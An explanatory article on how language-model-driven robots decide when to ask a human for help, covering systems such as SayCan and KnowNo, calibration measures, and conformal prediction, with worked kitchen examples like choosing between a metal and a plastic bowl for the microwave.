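# When should a robot ask a human? Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction in language-model-driven robots

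## How a language-model robot picks an action, and what it means to ask a human

Language-model-driven robots take orders in ordinary words. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, turns the order into a next action, which the robot then carries out. The approach took shape around 2022. Nobody has to program in everyday knowledge about kitchens, tools and household habits, because the model already has a good deal of it. But the model can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and the robot acts on the answer. Roboticists have therefore looked for rules to decide when the robot should act on its own and when it should ask a person first.

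### From an instruction to a movement

The usual design has two parts, a language model that acts as the planner and a controller that moves the robot. The planner takes the user's instruction and a description of the scene, and outputs a short phrase such as "pick up the sponge". The scene description often comes from an object detector (software that labels the things in a camera image), though in some experiments a person provides it. The controller turns the phrase into joint movements, but only for a fixed set of skills that engineers have already trained or scripted.

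An early system of this kind, SayCan, shows the mechanism plainly. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, drew up 551 skills for a mobile robot in an office kitchen, each with a description in words. For every skill the system multiplies two probabilities:

p(the skill is a sensible next step | instruction) × p(the skill will succeed | present state of the scene)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second comes from a value function, a separate model that has learned from trial runs how likely each skill is to work from a given starting point. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds that skill's description to the text, and repeats the calculation until "done" has the highest product. The second factor is needed because a language model alone may suggest actions the robot cannot carry out, such as using a vacuum cleaner on a spilled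 drink in a room that has no vacuum cleaner.

SayCan's language model received no feedback on whether a step had worked. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) gave the planner short lines of text after each step, stating whether the skill had succeeded and which objects were in view. Over 120 kitchen trials, some of which the experimenters deliberately disrupted, the success rate was 60.4%, compared with 30.8% for SayCan. They also noted that the planner can achieve only what the robot's skills allow, even with a better language model.

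Robots from 2026 still follow this outline. In *FRAMES* (2026), a system for a simulated humanoid, the planner receives the instruction, the current observation, a record of earlier steps and the skill library, and proposes a single next action for a fixed controller to carry out. The laboratory robot in *Robo-MLT* (2026) uses a general-purpose model, with no extra training, to arrange seven skills into a blood gas analysis.

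A vision-language-action policy, or VLA, takes in the camera image and the instruction and outputs movements directly. It produces no list of options in words, so a person has nothing to choose from. An engineer can still measure how much the movements vary when the policy runs several times on the same scene, but Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that this variation is an unreliable sign of trouble. There are several good ways to grasp a cup, and a policy that varies between them may succeed with any of them.

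The two designs now overlap. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports that more and more VLA systems place a planner on top, although the plan may be waypoints or a sketched path instead of words. One well-known VLA, π0.5, first predicts a subtask in words and then generates continuous motion to match. A person can inspect and correct a readable step like this, but the motion may not follow the plan. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* also points to earlier work on executors that stray from their planner's path.

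### The bowl and the microwave

A user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one metal and one plastic. The user means the plastic one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce KnowNo, the system that most later work on asking starts from. The paper defines a scenario as an environment, an instruction and the user's goal. The robot observes the environment and hears the instruction, but it has to infer the goal.

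KnowNo's planner prompts a language model with a few examples from other scenes, followed by the current scene with its two bowls. The model writes four candidate options, including "put plastic bowl in microwave" and "put metal bowl in microwave". The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list, labels the options A to E, and asks the model which one is correct. The probability the model assigns to each letter is that option's confidence score. A robot that simply runs the highest-scoring option will put one of the two bowls in the microwave, and if it is the metal bowl, it may damage the microwave or start a fire.

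Ren and colleagues used RT-1, an end-to-end policy that works from raw observations, for most of the picking and placing in their kitchen. For the bowl, however, they scripted the motion and assumed that the robot knew where the objects were, so the trial tests the robot's choice of bowl much more than its movement.

### Why the robot might be in doubt

Doubt about the bowl can have three sources, and a low confidence score does not tell them apart.

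The instruction may be ambiguous. The user said "the bowl", but there are two, and only the user knows which one they meant. A larger model can better predict what people usually mean, but it cannot look up which bowl this user meant.

The model may also lack knowledge. Perhaps it has not learned a firm link between metal and microwave fires, or perhaps the scene description calls both objects "bowl" and leaves out the material. The missing fact is about the world, so a better model or a second look with the camera could supply it as well as the user could. The two sources interact. Without the link between metal and danger, a planner has no basis for choosing between the bowls. With it, the planner has a strong reason to infer that the user means the plastic one, which removes most of the ambiguity.

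Or the robot may lack the skill. The user has said "the plastic bowl" and the planner has chosen correctly, but the gripper cannot open the microwave door. More information about what the user wants will not help.

Whether a command is clear, ambiguous or infeasible depends on the robot as much as on the wording. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "he looks tired, can you help him?", said in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. A cooking robot can take this as a request to make coffee. For a cleaning robot the command may be infeasible, and a massage robot would need to know more. The system first measures whether the planner is uncertain. If it is, the system asks the language model whether a robot with these abilities could do the task, and labels the command ambiguous if the answer is yes and infeasible if it is no. It sorted 71% of commands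 correctly into the three categories with the best of the three language models tested, and 45% with the weakest. Those models are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to robots in 2026, but they show that the sorting step can introduce errors of its own.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds unsafe instructions as a separate class. An order to heat the metal bowl, for example, is clear and within the robot's abilities, but the robot should not carry it out.

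An instruction can also be ambiguous without the model's scores showing it. Ren and colleagues report a trial in which the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but the counter had two drawers. The model strongly favoured the top one, so KnowNo did not ask which was meant. The trial counted as a success because the user did mean the top drawer, but the researchers attributed the result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

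### Forms of deferral

Deferral means handing a decision to a person. The least demanding form is a clarifying question, such as "The metal bowl or the plastic one?" This suits ambiguous instructions because the user can supply the missing fact in one word. KnowNo defers this way. It shows the person the options it has not ruled out, often reworded as a natural question, and the person picks one. In the bowl example, the answer "plastic" also happens to make up for a gap in the planner's knowledge, though the planner never receives the reason.

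A yes/no confirmation proposes one action: "I am about to heat the metal bowl. Is that all right?" It suits a gap in knowledge, where one action clearly ranks first but the planner has little basis for expecting it to turn out well. Derner cites a gate for phone-operating software that sorts actions into execute, confirm and block. But a confirmation gives the robot less information than a choice would. With four bowls on the counter, a "no" would still leave three to choose from. Confirmation also depends on some signal that the action is risky, and a planner that lacks the fact about metal won't produce one.

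When the robot lacks the skill, words do not help, and it needs a person to take over by guiding the arm or putting the bowl in the microwave by hand. Yuan and colleagues built a system that distinguishes this case from ambiguity. A policy proposes several movements, a learned simulator predicts the result of each, and a second model describes the results in words. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then judges which results match the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If more than one option remains plausible, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to intervene in the movement and uses the correction to train an addition to the policy. The researchers treat questions as easy for a person and interventions as demanding. A robot that confuses ambiguity with a missing skill therefore either wastes a person's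 effort or gets an answer it cannot use, such as "plastic" when its gripper can hold neither bowl.

The last form is a halt, where the robot stops and leaves the task undone. This is appropriate when the microwave door is jammed and nobody is free to take over, or when only the metal bowl is left on the counter. Derner's gate refuses infeasible and unsafe instructions outright. One reason not to ask about an unsafe instruction is that a person who insists may talk the robot into following it.

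### Earlier rules for when to ask

SayCan had no such rule and always ran the skill with the highest product. Ren and colleagues tested the same approach in their own kitchen by letting the robot execute its top-scored option without human help. It chose a correct plan in 62% of scenarios and completed 51% of the tasks. They had deliberately filled the scenarios with vague and risky instructions, so the test was harder than ordinary kitchen use.

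A second approach let the language model decide whether to ask. Huang and colleagues let their planner ask a person questions, and whether it did depended on the prompt. Ren and colleagues tested a simple version in which the model completes the sentence "I will" with an action, then completes a line that begins "Certain/Uncertain:". The method takes little computation, and at some success levels it compared well with the alternatives. But it has no setting to adjust, so a user who needs the robot to be right 95% of the time instead of 85% can only rewrite the prompt and see whether that works.

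Thresholds provide such a setting. Park and colleagues had the language model answer each command 15 times, varying the examples in the prompt and the order of the objects, and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. In their illustration, the command "pick a block" in front of a red, a yellow and a blue block yields three different blocks, so its uncertainty is high. The command about the bowl would also get a high value if the answers split between metal and plastic. The robot treats a command as uncertain when its value exceeds the 80th percentile of the values for a sample of clear commands, so about one in five clear commands from that sample is flagged as uncertain. The choice of percentile controls how often the robot doubts a clear command, but it doesn't limit how often the robot acts wrongly on an unclear one, for example by putting the metal bowl in the microwave.

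Hand-set thresholds are still in use. Derner's comparison of robot gates includes a recent one for smart homes that adds up three risk scores with fixed weights and cut-offs. He objects that such weights and cut-offs are not derived from the consequences of a mistake, so someone has to retune them whenever those consequences change.

### Enough help, and as little as possible

Ren and colleagues replaced the hand-set threshold with one they computed from labelled example scenarios by conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching a guaranteed error rate to a set of answers. Their first aim, which they call "calibrated confidence", was for the robot and its human helper together to succeed in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new scenarios, where ε is an error level the user chooses. With ε = 0.15, that means at least 85%. The term refers to this joint success rate, not to the trustworthiness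 of the model's scores. Their second aim was for the robot to need as little help as possible.

A robot can easily achieve either aim if it ignores the other. If it asks about every bowl, cup and drawer, it will nearly always do what the user wants, provided the user answers correctly, but it will save the user little trouble. A robot that never asks needs no help, but it will heat the metal bowl whenever the model ranks that option highest.

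Ren and colleagues measure help by the average number of options the robot offers the person, and they name the rate of human intervention as a target for later work. Cutting a list from four bowls to two improves their measure, even though the person still has to answer a question. Success means that the robot reaches the user's goal. If none of the options is right, the person halts the robot and the scenario counts as a failure, even if halting it prevented damage to the microwave.

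## Confidence scores and what it takes for them to be calibrated

Nearly every rule for asking starts from a confidence score. The model's scores must be calibrated for a score of 0.8 on "put plastic bowl in microwave" to mean an 80% chance that the user wants the plastic bowl. Nobody can check calibration on a single decision.

### Measuring calibration

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the standard definition. Let C be the confidence score, and let Y be 1 if the decision turns out right and 0 if it turns out wrong. The scores are perfectly calibrated if

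P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every value of c

Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the robot's decisions are right. For example, 80% of the decisions with a score of 0.8 are right, and 30% of those with a score of 0.3. For a planner, "right" usually means the option matches what the user wanted. For a policy that outputs movements directly, it means the robot goes on to complete the task.

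The usual measure of how far scores depart from this ideal is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An engineer sorts the decisions into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of right decisions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (decisions in bin ÷ all decisions) × |share right in bin − average score in bin|

Suppose a kitchen robot has made ten decisions, and its user has checked each one.

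| Confidence score | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.19. Most of it comes from the top row, where the robot is overconfident and would be most likely to act without asking.

The measured error depends on the choice of bins. With all ten decisions in one bin, the average score is 0.71 and the share right is 0.60, so the error falls to 0.11, because underconfidence in the lower rows cancels some of the overconfidence in the top one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better calibrated. Ten decisions are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. If one outcome in the bottom row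 had been different, its share right would have been 0% or 100% instead of 50%.

### Calibrated but no help in deciding when to ask

Now suppose the robot gives all ten decisions a score of 0.6, and six of them are right. The ECE is zero, but the scores are useless for deciding when to ask, since any threshold makes the robot either ask every time or never ask.

Another robot gives five decisions a score of 0.8, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a score of 0.4, and two of them are right. Its ECE is also zero. If it asks about the five low-scoring decisions, it catches three of its four mistakes, and only one of the five actions it takes without help is wrong.

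Two further measures detect this difference. The Brier score is the average of (C − Y)², which is low when scores are both calibrated and informative, so lower is better. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones perfectly.

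| Scores for ten decisions, six of them right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, as in the first table | 0.19 | 0.285 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 for every decision | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for five decisions, 0.4 for five | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

An engineer can often repair poor calibration afterwards by fitting a curve that maps raw scores to the success rates seen in labelled examples. The curve normally keeps the scores in the same order, so it can lower the ECE but cannot make the scores better at separating the robot's doubtful decisions from its reliable ones.

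### The probability of a sentence or of a letter

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. The most direct score for an option is the product of these probabilities over the whole sentence. Each probability is below 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an option of five tokens scores 0.59 and an option of ten tokens scores 0.35. Different wordings of one action also split the probability between them, which lowers the score of each. Ren and colleagues give the example of "open the top drawer and put the sponge in it" and "put the sponge in the top drawer by first opening it".

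KnowNo's multiple-choice format deals with both problems. The prompt asks for options that differ in meaning, and every answer is a single letter, so length no longer affects the score. The format also resembles the multiple-choice tests in the model's training data.

Ren and colleagues measured the benefit of letter scores over sentence scores on a simulated tabletop, using the same conformal procedure for both with ε = 0.15. The options varied most in length when the instruction was vague about numbers, as in "a few blocks". For these instructions, the robot asked in every task with sentence scores and in 79% of tasks with letter scores, and it offered an average of 4.06 and 2.17 options, respectively. The options varied least in length when the instruction was vague about the names of objects, and the robot asked in 32% of tasks with sentence scores and 18% with letter scores. Correcting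 the sentence scores for length did not help, as the robot then asked in 100% of tasks with vague numbers and 36% of tasks with vague names. Length bias therefore explains only part of the difference, and the researchers suggest that the question format itself draws more accurate confidence from the model.

The letters used to label the options can also bias the scores. When the team tried GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in 2023, it favoured D and E over A and B. With such a model, the plastic bowl scores lower when it is labelled A than when it is labelled D. Shuffling the options stops the bias from always favouring the same kind of answer, but it can still affect any single decision. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and its preferences are little guide to which letters a 2026 model might favour, so engineers have to test each model for this bias.

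### Scores for models that return only text

Some commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed for such models and translates instructions in everyday language into logical formulas for a robot. It sends the model the same question several times and scores each answer by its share of the responses. If 14 of 20 responses name the plastic bowl, that answer scores 0.7. The researchers call this score a coarse proxy for confidence, and with 20 samples it can only move in steps of 0.05.

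Their program merges answers that are close in meaning, so "grab the bowl" and "pick up the bowl" count as one answer. Merging is harder for actions than for ordinary text because, as Lin and colleagues point out, whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task, which the wording may not reveal.

A model can also report its confidence in words or as a number, which is the easiest method. In their review of earlier work, Lin and colleagues write that models tend to give high, round numbers. Training a model on human ratings of its answers can make this overconfidence worse.

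An ensemble combines the answers of several models, or of several versions of one model. Training many large language models would cost too much, so Ren and colleagues instead varied the worked examples in the prompt and counted how often each letter came up in 20 runs. The method did well at moderate success levels. In some scenarios, however, none of the 20 prompts produced the right answer, so the right option scored zero and any threshold above zero excluded it.

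An engineer with access to the model's internal activations can train a small classifier on them to predict whether the model's answer is right. Some planners have the model reason about what the user probably wants before it scores the options.

| Source of the score | What the robot needs from the model | Extra cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole sentence | Token probabilities | One scoring pass per option |
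| Probability of a letter | Token probabilities | One call that produces a single token |
| Frequency over repeated samples | Text only | One full answer per sample |
| Self-reported confidence | Text only | One more line of output |
| Ensemble over prompts | Text only | One answer per prompt, 20 in KnowNo's comparison |
| Classifier on internal activations | The model's internals | Very little, once trained on labelled examples |

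These costs add up over a long task. Taking 20 samples at each of 50 steps means 1,000 calls to the model.

### Stated confidence against a step counter

Lin and colleagues tested self-reported confidence in language-model agents, programs that work through a task in several steps. After each step, the agent gave an estimate of how likely it was to eventually succeed. The researchers compared these estimates with those of a simple statistical model whose only input was the number of the current step.

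The first task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require the agent to look up and combine facts, with a limit of six steps. The second was ALFWorld, a simulated household with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for stated confidence and the second is for the step number.

| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
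| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | 0.125 / 0.046 | 0.591 / 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | 0.209 / 0.021 | 0.533 / 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | 0.650 / 0.009 | 0.293 / 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, stated confidence was slightly better at ranking and worse calibrated, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the household tasks, it was worse at both ranking and calibration. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, which means that it tended to state higher confidence in runs that failed.

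The researchers also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, on the same 300 HotpotQA questions. It answered 72% of them correctly, and its stated confidence ranked the runs better than the step number did, a difference that held after the correction. But its calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of the older Qwen model.

The step number does well in the household because successful runs finish early, while failing ones continue towards the limit. It would still be a poor trigger for questions, because at the first step it is the same whether there is one bowl on the counter or two. Its good performance is better taken as a sign that the stated confidence added little.

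Llama's results also include a real case of calibrated but useless scores. After the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, the calibration error fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. Recalibration had given practically every step the same score of about 0.11, the average success rate over all recorded steps.

Both models' calibration also worsened during a run, which averages over the whole run did not show. Over the first ten steps in the household, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 percentage points too low, and over the last ten it was 42 points too high. Llama's was 30 points too high at the start and 83 points too high at the end. Both models' stated confidence in their first faulty action averaged about 0.85.

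Lin and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and tasks they studied, and three of their four models are small or mid-sized. They also tested forecasts of final success, whereas KnowNo uses letter probabilities to choose a next action. Scores can be calibrated for single steps but not for the whole task, because multiplying calibrated step scores does not generally produce a calibrated task score.

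### Policies that output movements

VLAs have no list of options to score, but some produce tokens. OpenVLA, for example, outputs seven tokens for each movement, six for the arm and one for the gripper. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and tested whether this average predicted success. They took the score before the robot moved, when a question or a handover could still prevent an accident.

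They tested four models on four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulator for robot arms, with 500 trials for each combination. They calculated the ECE using 12 bins of equal size. Each cell below gives the success rate, then the ECE.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83% / 0.088 | 88% / 0.060 | 76% / 0.151 | 53% / 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86% / 0.113 | 94% / 0.046 | 85% / 0.129 | 77% / 0.175 |
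| UniVLA | 97% / 0.162 | 96% / 0.082 | 96% / 0.116 | 93% / 0.134 |
| NORA | 89% / 0.099 | 96% / 0.210 | 88% / 0.065 | 67% / 0.184 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct were better calibrated on the tasks they were better at. UniVLA and NORA did not follow this pattern, and NORA was worst calibrated on the group of tasks where it had its highest success rate. Zollo and Zemel suspect that the difference comes from the design of the tokens, which in UniVLA and NORA are compressed codes for movements and do not correspond to single directions of motion.

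We can also use their figures to compare the models' scores with a constant score for every trial in a group, equal to that group's success rate s. The constant would have a Brier score of s × (1 − s). For OpenVLA on the group called "10", that is 0.249, while the model's own scores had a Brier score of 0.398. The constant has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score in all 22 combinations the researchers tested, including six with compressed versions of OpenVLA. The comparison favors the constant a little, because it uses a success rate that is known only after the trials, and recalibration could close some of the gap. Still, the raw scores before the first movement are a weak basis for deciding which trials to hand to a person.

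In the settings where the researchers tracked the scores over time, calibration improved once the robot was moving, until about halfway through the task, and then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a wine bottle may still assign high confidence to its next movement, even though it can no longer complete the task.

Zollo and Zemel also tried two ways to improve calibration. First, they reworded each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the confidence scores, while the robot still carried out the original instruction. This cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks and from 0.151 to 0.116 on the Goal tasks, but made little difference for the other three models. Second, they fitted a separate correction for each direction of motion, which in some cases reduced the calibration error by almost 20% compared with a single correction for all directions. They tested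 both methods in simulation, with models already tuned to the tasks. Measuring calibration this closely on real robots would take thousands of trials.

*CalVLA* (2026) attributes the weakness to training. A policy trained to imitate demonstrations learns which movement a person would make next, but not whether the attempt will succeed. *CalVLA* therefore trains the policy further on the outcomes of its attempts, so that its token probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones.

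The raw probabilities may still hold useful information. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) trained a separate estimate of success using a reinforcement learning method. The method adjusts the estimate at each step toward the estimate at the next step, and the last estimate toward the actual outcome. With this kind of calibration, single-step action probabilities became competitive with other measures of uncertainty on both simulated and real-robot data.

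Many newer policies generate continuous motion and have no token probabilities. *VLAConf* (2026) therefore computes confidence from the policy's internal features, which works for policies with or without token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses an ensemble and checks whether tasks with higher uncertainty have lower success rates. This tests how well the scores rank tasks, although the paper calls it a test of calibration. The scores could rank every task correctly without any of them matching a success rate.

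### Why look for a guarantee that does without calibration

If a planner's scores were calibrated, a robot could add options to a list, starting with the highest score, until their total passed a target such as 85%, and ask a human whenever the list held more than one option. Ren and colleagues tried this with their letter scores and found that it did not reliably achieve the target success rate. In their kitchen trials, they had to set the target at 76% to get a correct plan in 87% of scenarios. Some overshoot is normal with this method, because the last option added usually carries the total past the target. But a user who sets a target of 76% can't know in advance what success rate will result.

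Recalibration would help, but it needs labelled scenarios and still doesn't give the user a limit on how often the robot will be wrong. Conformal prediction leaves the scores unchanged. It uses the labelled scenarios to measure how low the right option's score tends to fall, and sets the threshold accordingly. If the scores are poor, the threshold drops, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often.

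GPT-3.5, which is biased toward options D and E, shows this effect. Ren and colleagues tested it on the kitchen scenarios without the physical robot, aiming for a correct plan in 85% of them. The plan was correct in 87%, the same rate as with PaLM-2L, the Google model they used for most of their experiments. But GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L.

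## Prediction sets and the coverage guarantee for a single decision

Conformal prediction replaces the robot's single best guess with a prediction set, a list of the options it cannot yet rule out. KnowNo uses the most common version, split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using examples separate from the model's training data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the method works with any existing model and takes only a few lines of code.

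### From labelled scenarios to a threshold

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect N scenarios like those the robot will meet. Run the planner on each one to get its candidate options and their confidence scores, and have a person mark the right option.
2. For each scenario, compute the nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model rated the right answer badly.
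3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean "round up".
4. In a new scenario, keep every option whose confidence is at least 1 − q.

Suppose an engineer has labelled 19 kitchen scenarios and the user accepts an error level of ε = 0.1. These invented nonconformity scores are already sorted:

0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.53, 0.58, 0.64, 0.71, 0.79, 0.93

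The position is ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.79. The robot therefore keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.21.

The numbers are chosen to match the cutoff of 0.21 in Ren and colleagues' illustration of the two bowls. There, the model gives 0.44 to putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 to putting the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 to putting the plastic bowl in the recycling bin, and 0.03 to putting the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Only the two microwave options pass the cutoff, so the prediction set contains both and the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

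KnowNo acts alone only when the prediction set holds exactly one option. Later planners have kept this rule, including the one in *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2026).

The user's choice of ε can change whether the robot asks for help. With ε = 0.25, the same 19 scores give a threshold of 0.58 and a cutoff of 0.42. Now only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot heats it without asking, although its score is just 0.03 higher than the metal bowl's.

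### Why the set contains the right option often enough

The set contains the right option exactly when that option's nonconformity score is at most q. In the example, this happens when the new scenario's score is at most the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores.

The proof requires only that the 19 calibration scenarios and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Scenarios drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition. For simplicity, this explanation also assumes that no two scores are equal. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20, from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest). It is below the 18th smallest calibration score if its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%.

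The same argument for any N gives

P(right option is in the set) = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ ÷ (N + 1) ≥ 1 − ε

The N + 1 in the formula counts the new scenario along with the calibration scenarios. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − ε by at most 1/(N + 1), which is a quarter of a percentage point for 400 calibration scenarios.

The proof assumes exchangeability, which can fail when the robot moves to a home unlike those in its calibration set. The proof does not depend on how the model produced its scores or how many options it proposed.

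### Poor scores and empty sets

The proof depends only on the ranks of the scores, so bad scores make the sets larger but cannot break the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case of scores that are pure noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of options, large enough to include the right one at the required rate. For a planner with five options and a target of 85%, each option must be in the set 85% of the time, so the average set holds 4.25 options. A robot with such a planner would have to ask in at least four scenarios out of five, and its questions would barely narrow the choice.

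The cutoff rises when the model gives the correct options higher confidence on the calibration data. KnowNo's five confidence scores add up to 1, so if the cutoff is above 0.5, the prediction set contains either one option or none.

An empty set means that every option scored below the cutoff, though one of them may still be right. With ε = 0.3, for example, the 19 invented scores give a cutoff of 0.47, and neither bowl reaches it, although the user wants one of them in the microwave. The model gave both bowls lower scores than it gave the right option in most of the calibration scenarios. An empty set always counts as a miss, because it cannot contain the right option.

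Under KnowNo's rule, the robot asks a person for help whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one option, including when the set is empty. But with an empty set, the robot has no options to show, and under the written rule the person can only halt it. An engineer could add the highest-scoring option to every empty set, which would never lower coverage, but the robot would then act without asking even though the model was unsure of every option. Showing the person the full list of options is safer.

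### A guarantee for one particular calibration set

The 90% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it averages over all the new scenarios the robot might meet and all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. In practice, the engineer collects one calibration set and the robot uses it for every decision. If the 19 scenarios in that set happen to be easy, the threshold will be too strict and the robot will miss the right option more often than the user agreed to.

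If the scenarios are independent and the scores have no ties, coverage varies from one calibration set to another according to a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are N + 1 − v and v, where v = ⌊(N + 1)ε⌋ and the brackets mean "round down". For the 19 scenarios, the parameters are 18 and 2. The average coverage is 90%, but in the lower tail of the distribution, about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 85%, and one in twelve gives coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the average.

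More examples reduce this variation. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the Beta distribution is about ε(1 − ε)/(N + 2), so halving the spread takes about four times as many examples. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% when ε = 0.1.

Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and make up for the smaller number with a stricter error level, written ε̂. They rely on a dataset-conditional guarantee, which applies to the calibration set the engineer actually has:

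coverage ≥ the δ-quantile of Beta(N + 1 − v, v), with v = ⌊(N + 1)ε̂⌋

The δ-quantile is the value that coverage falls below with probability δ. The researchers set δ = 0.01, so the guarantee fails for at most 1% of calibration sets.

If the engineer used ε = 0.15 for a target of 85%, the threshold would be the 341st smallest of the 400 scores, and coverage would fall below 85% for nearly half of all calibration sets. The engineer therefore looks for the largest v at which the 1% quantile of Beta(401 − v, v) is at least 0.85. This is v = 44, since the quantile falls just short at 45. The stricter error level is ε̂ ≈ 0.11, which moves the threshold up to position ⌈401 × 0.89⌉ = 357.

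Coverage now averages 357/401, or 89%. The extra four percentage points are needed to be 99% sure that coverage with this calibration set is at least 85%, but they also mean longer lists and more questions for the user.

Neither guarantee holds for each kind of scenario separately. Angelopoulos and Bates describe two groups that make up 90% and 10% of cases. If the prediction sets always contain the right answer for the larger group and never for the smaller one, coverage is still 90%. A kitchen robot's prediction sets could include the right answer for every drink and miss it for every bowl, and the robot could still meet its coverage target. An engineer who can tell the kinds apart in advance can calibrate each one separately, but each then needs its own calibration set.

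### How many examples a strict target needs

The threshold must be one of the N calibration scores, so its position cannot be higher than N:

(N + 1)(1 − ε) ≤ N, which gives N ≥ (1 − ε)/ε

With fewer examples, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of available scores. The threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set includes every option. Coverage is 100%, but the robot asks a human every time.

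The dataset-conditional guarantee needs more examples. Even if the engineer uses the largest calibration score as the threshold, the δ-quantile of coverage is δ^(1/N), which must be at least 1 − ε. The last column of the table comes from this condition.

| Error level ε | Fewest examples, marginal guarantee | Fewest examples, guarantee for 99% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 | 29 |
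| 0.1 | 9 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 459 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 46,050 |

A robot that makes 100 decisions a day with ε = 0.01 can still miss the right option once a day on average. Lowering ε to 0.0001 would cut this to about once in 100 days, but the calibration set would take much longer to label. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step scenarios. At that rate, 9,999 examples would take more than 37 hours.

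With these minimum numbers, the threshold is also fragile. It is the worst score in the calibration set, so one strange scenario or labelling mistake can push the cutoff close to zero. Nearly every option then passes, and the robot still meets its target, but only by asking nearly all the time.

### From coverage to a completed task

For single-step decisions, Ren and colleagues connect the coverage of prediction sets to task completion, which is what the user cares about. They prove that if the robot asks for help whenever the set does not contain exactly one option, then with probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, it completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks.

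The proof considers three cases. If the set holds only the right option, the robot carries it out. If the set holds the right option along with others, the person picks the right one. If the right option is missing, the task counts as a failure, and coverage limits how often this happens. The third case includes both wrong actions and tasks that the person halts, so the proposition does not separately limit the unassisted error rate, which is the share of wrong actions among those the robot takes without asking.

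The proposition rests on several assumptions:

- Calibration scenarios and new scenarios are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The text given to the language model describes the relevant objects correctly.
- The person always gives the right answer.
- The robot can carry out whatever action it or the person chooses.

The basic version also assumes that each scenario has exactly one right option, but there may be several. For instance, a user who asks for a cola might accept either Coke or Pepsi. Ren and colleagues handle this by calibrating on the acceptable option with the highest confidence score, so the set contains that option at the guaranteed rate.

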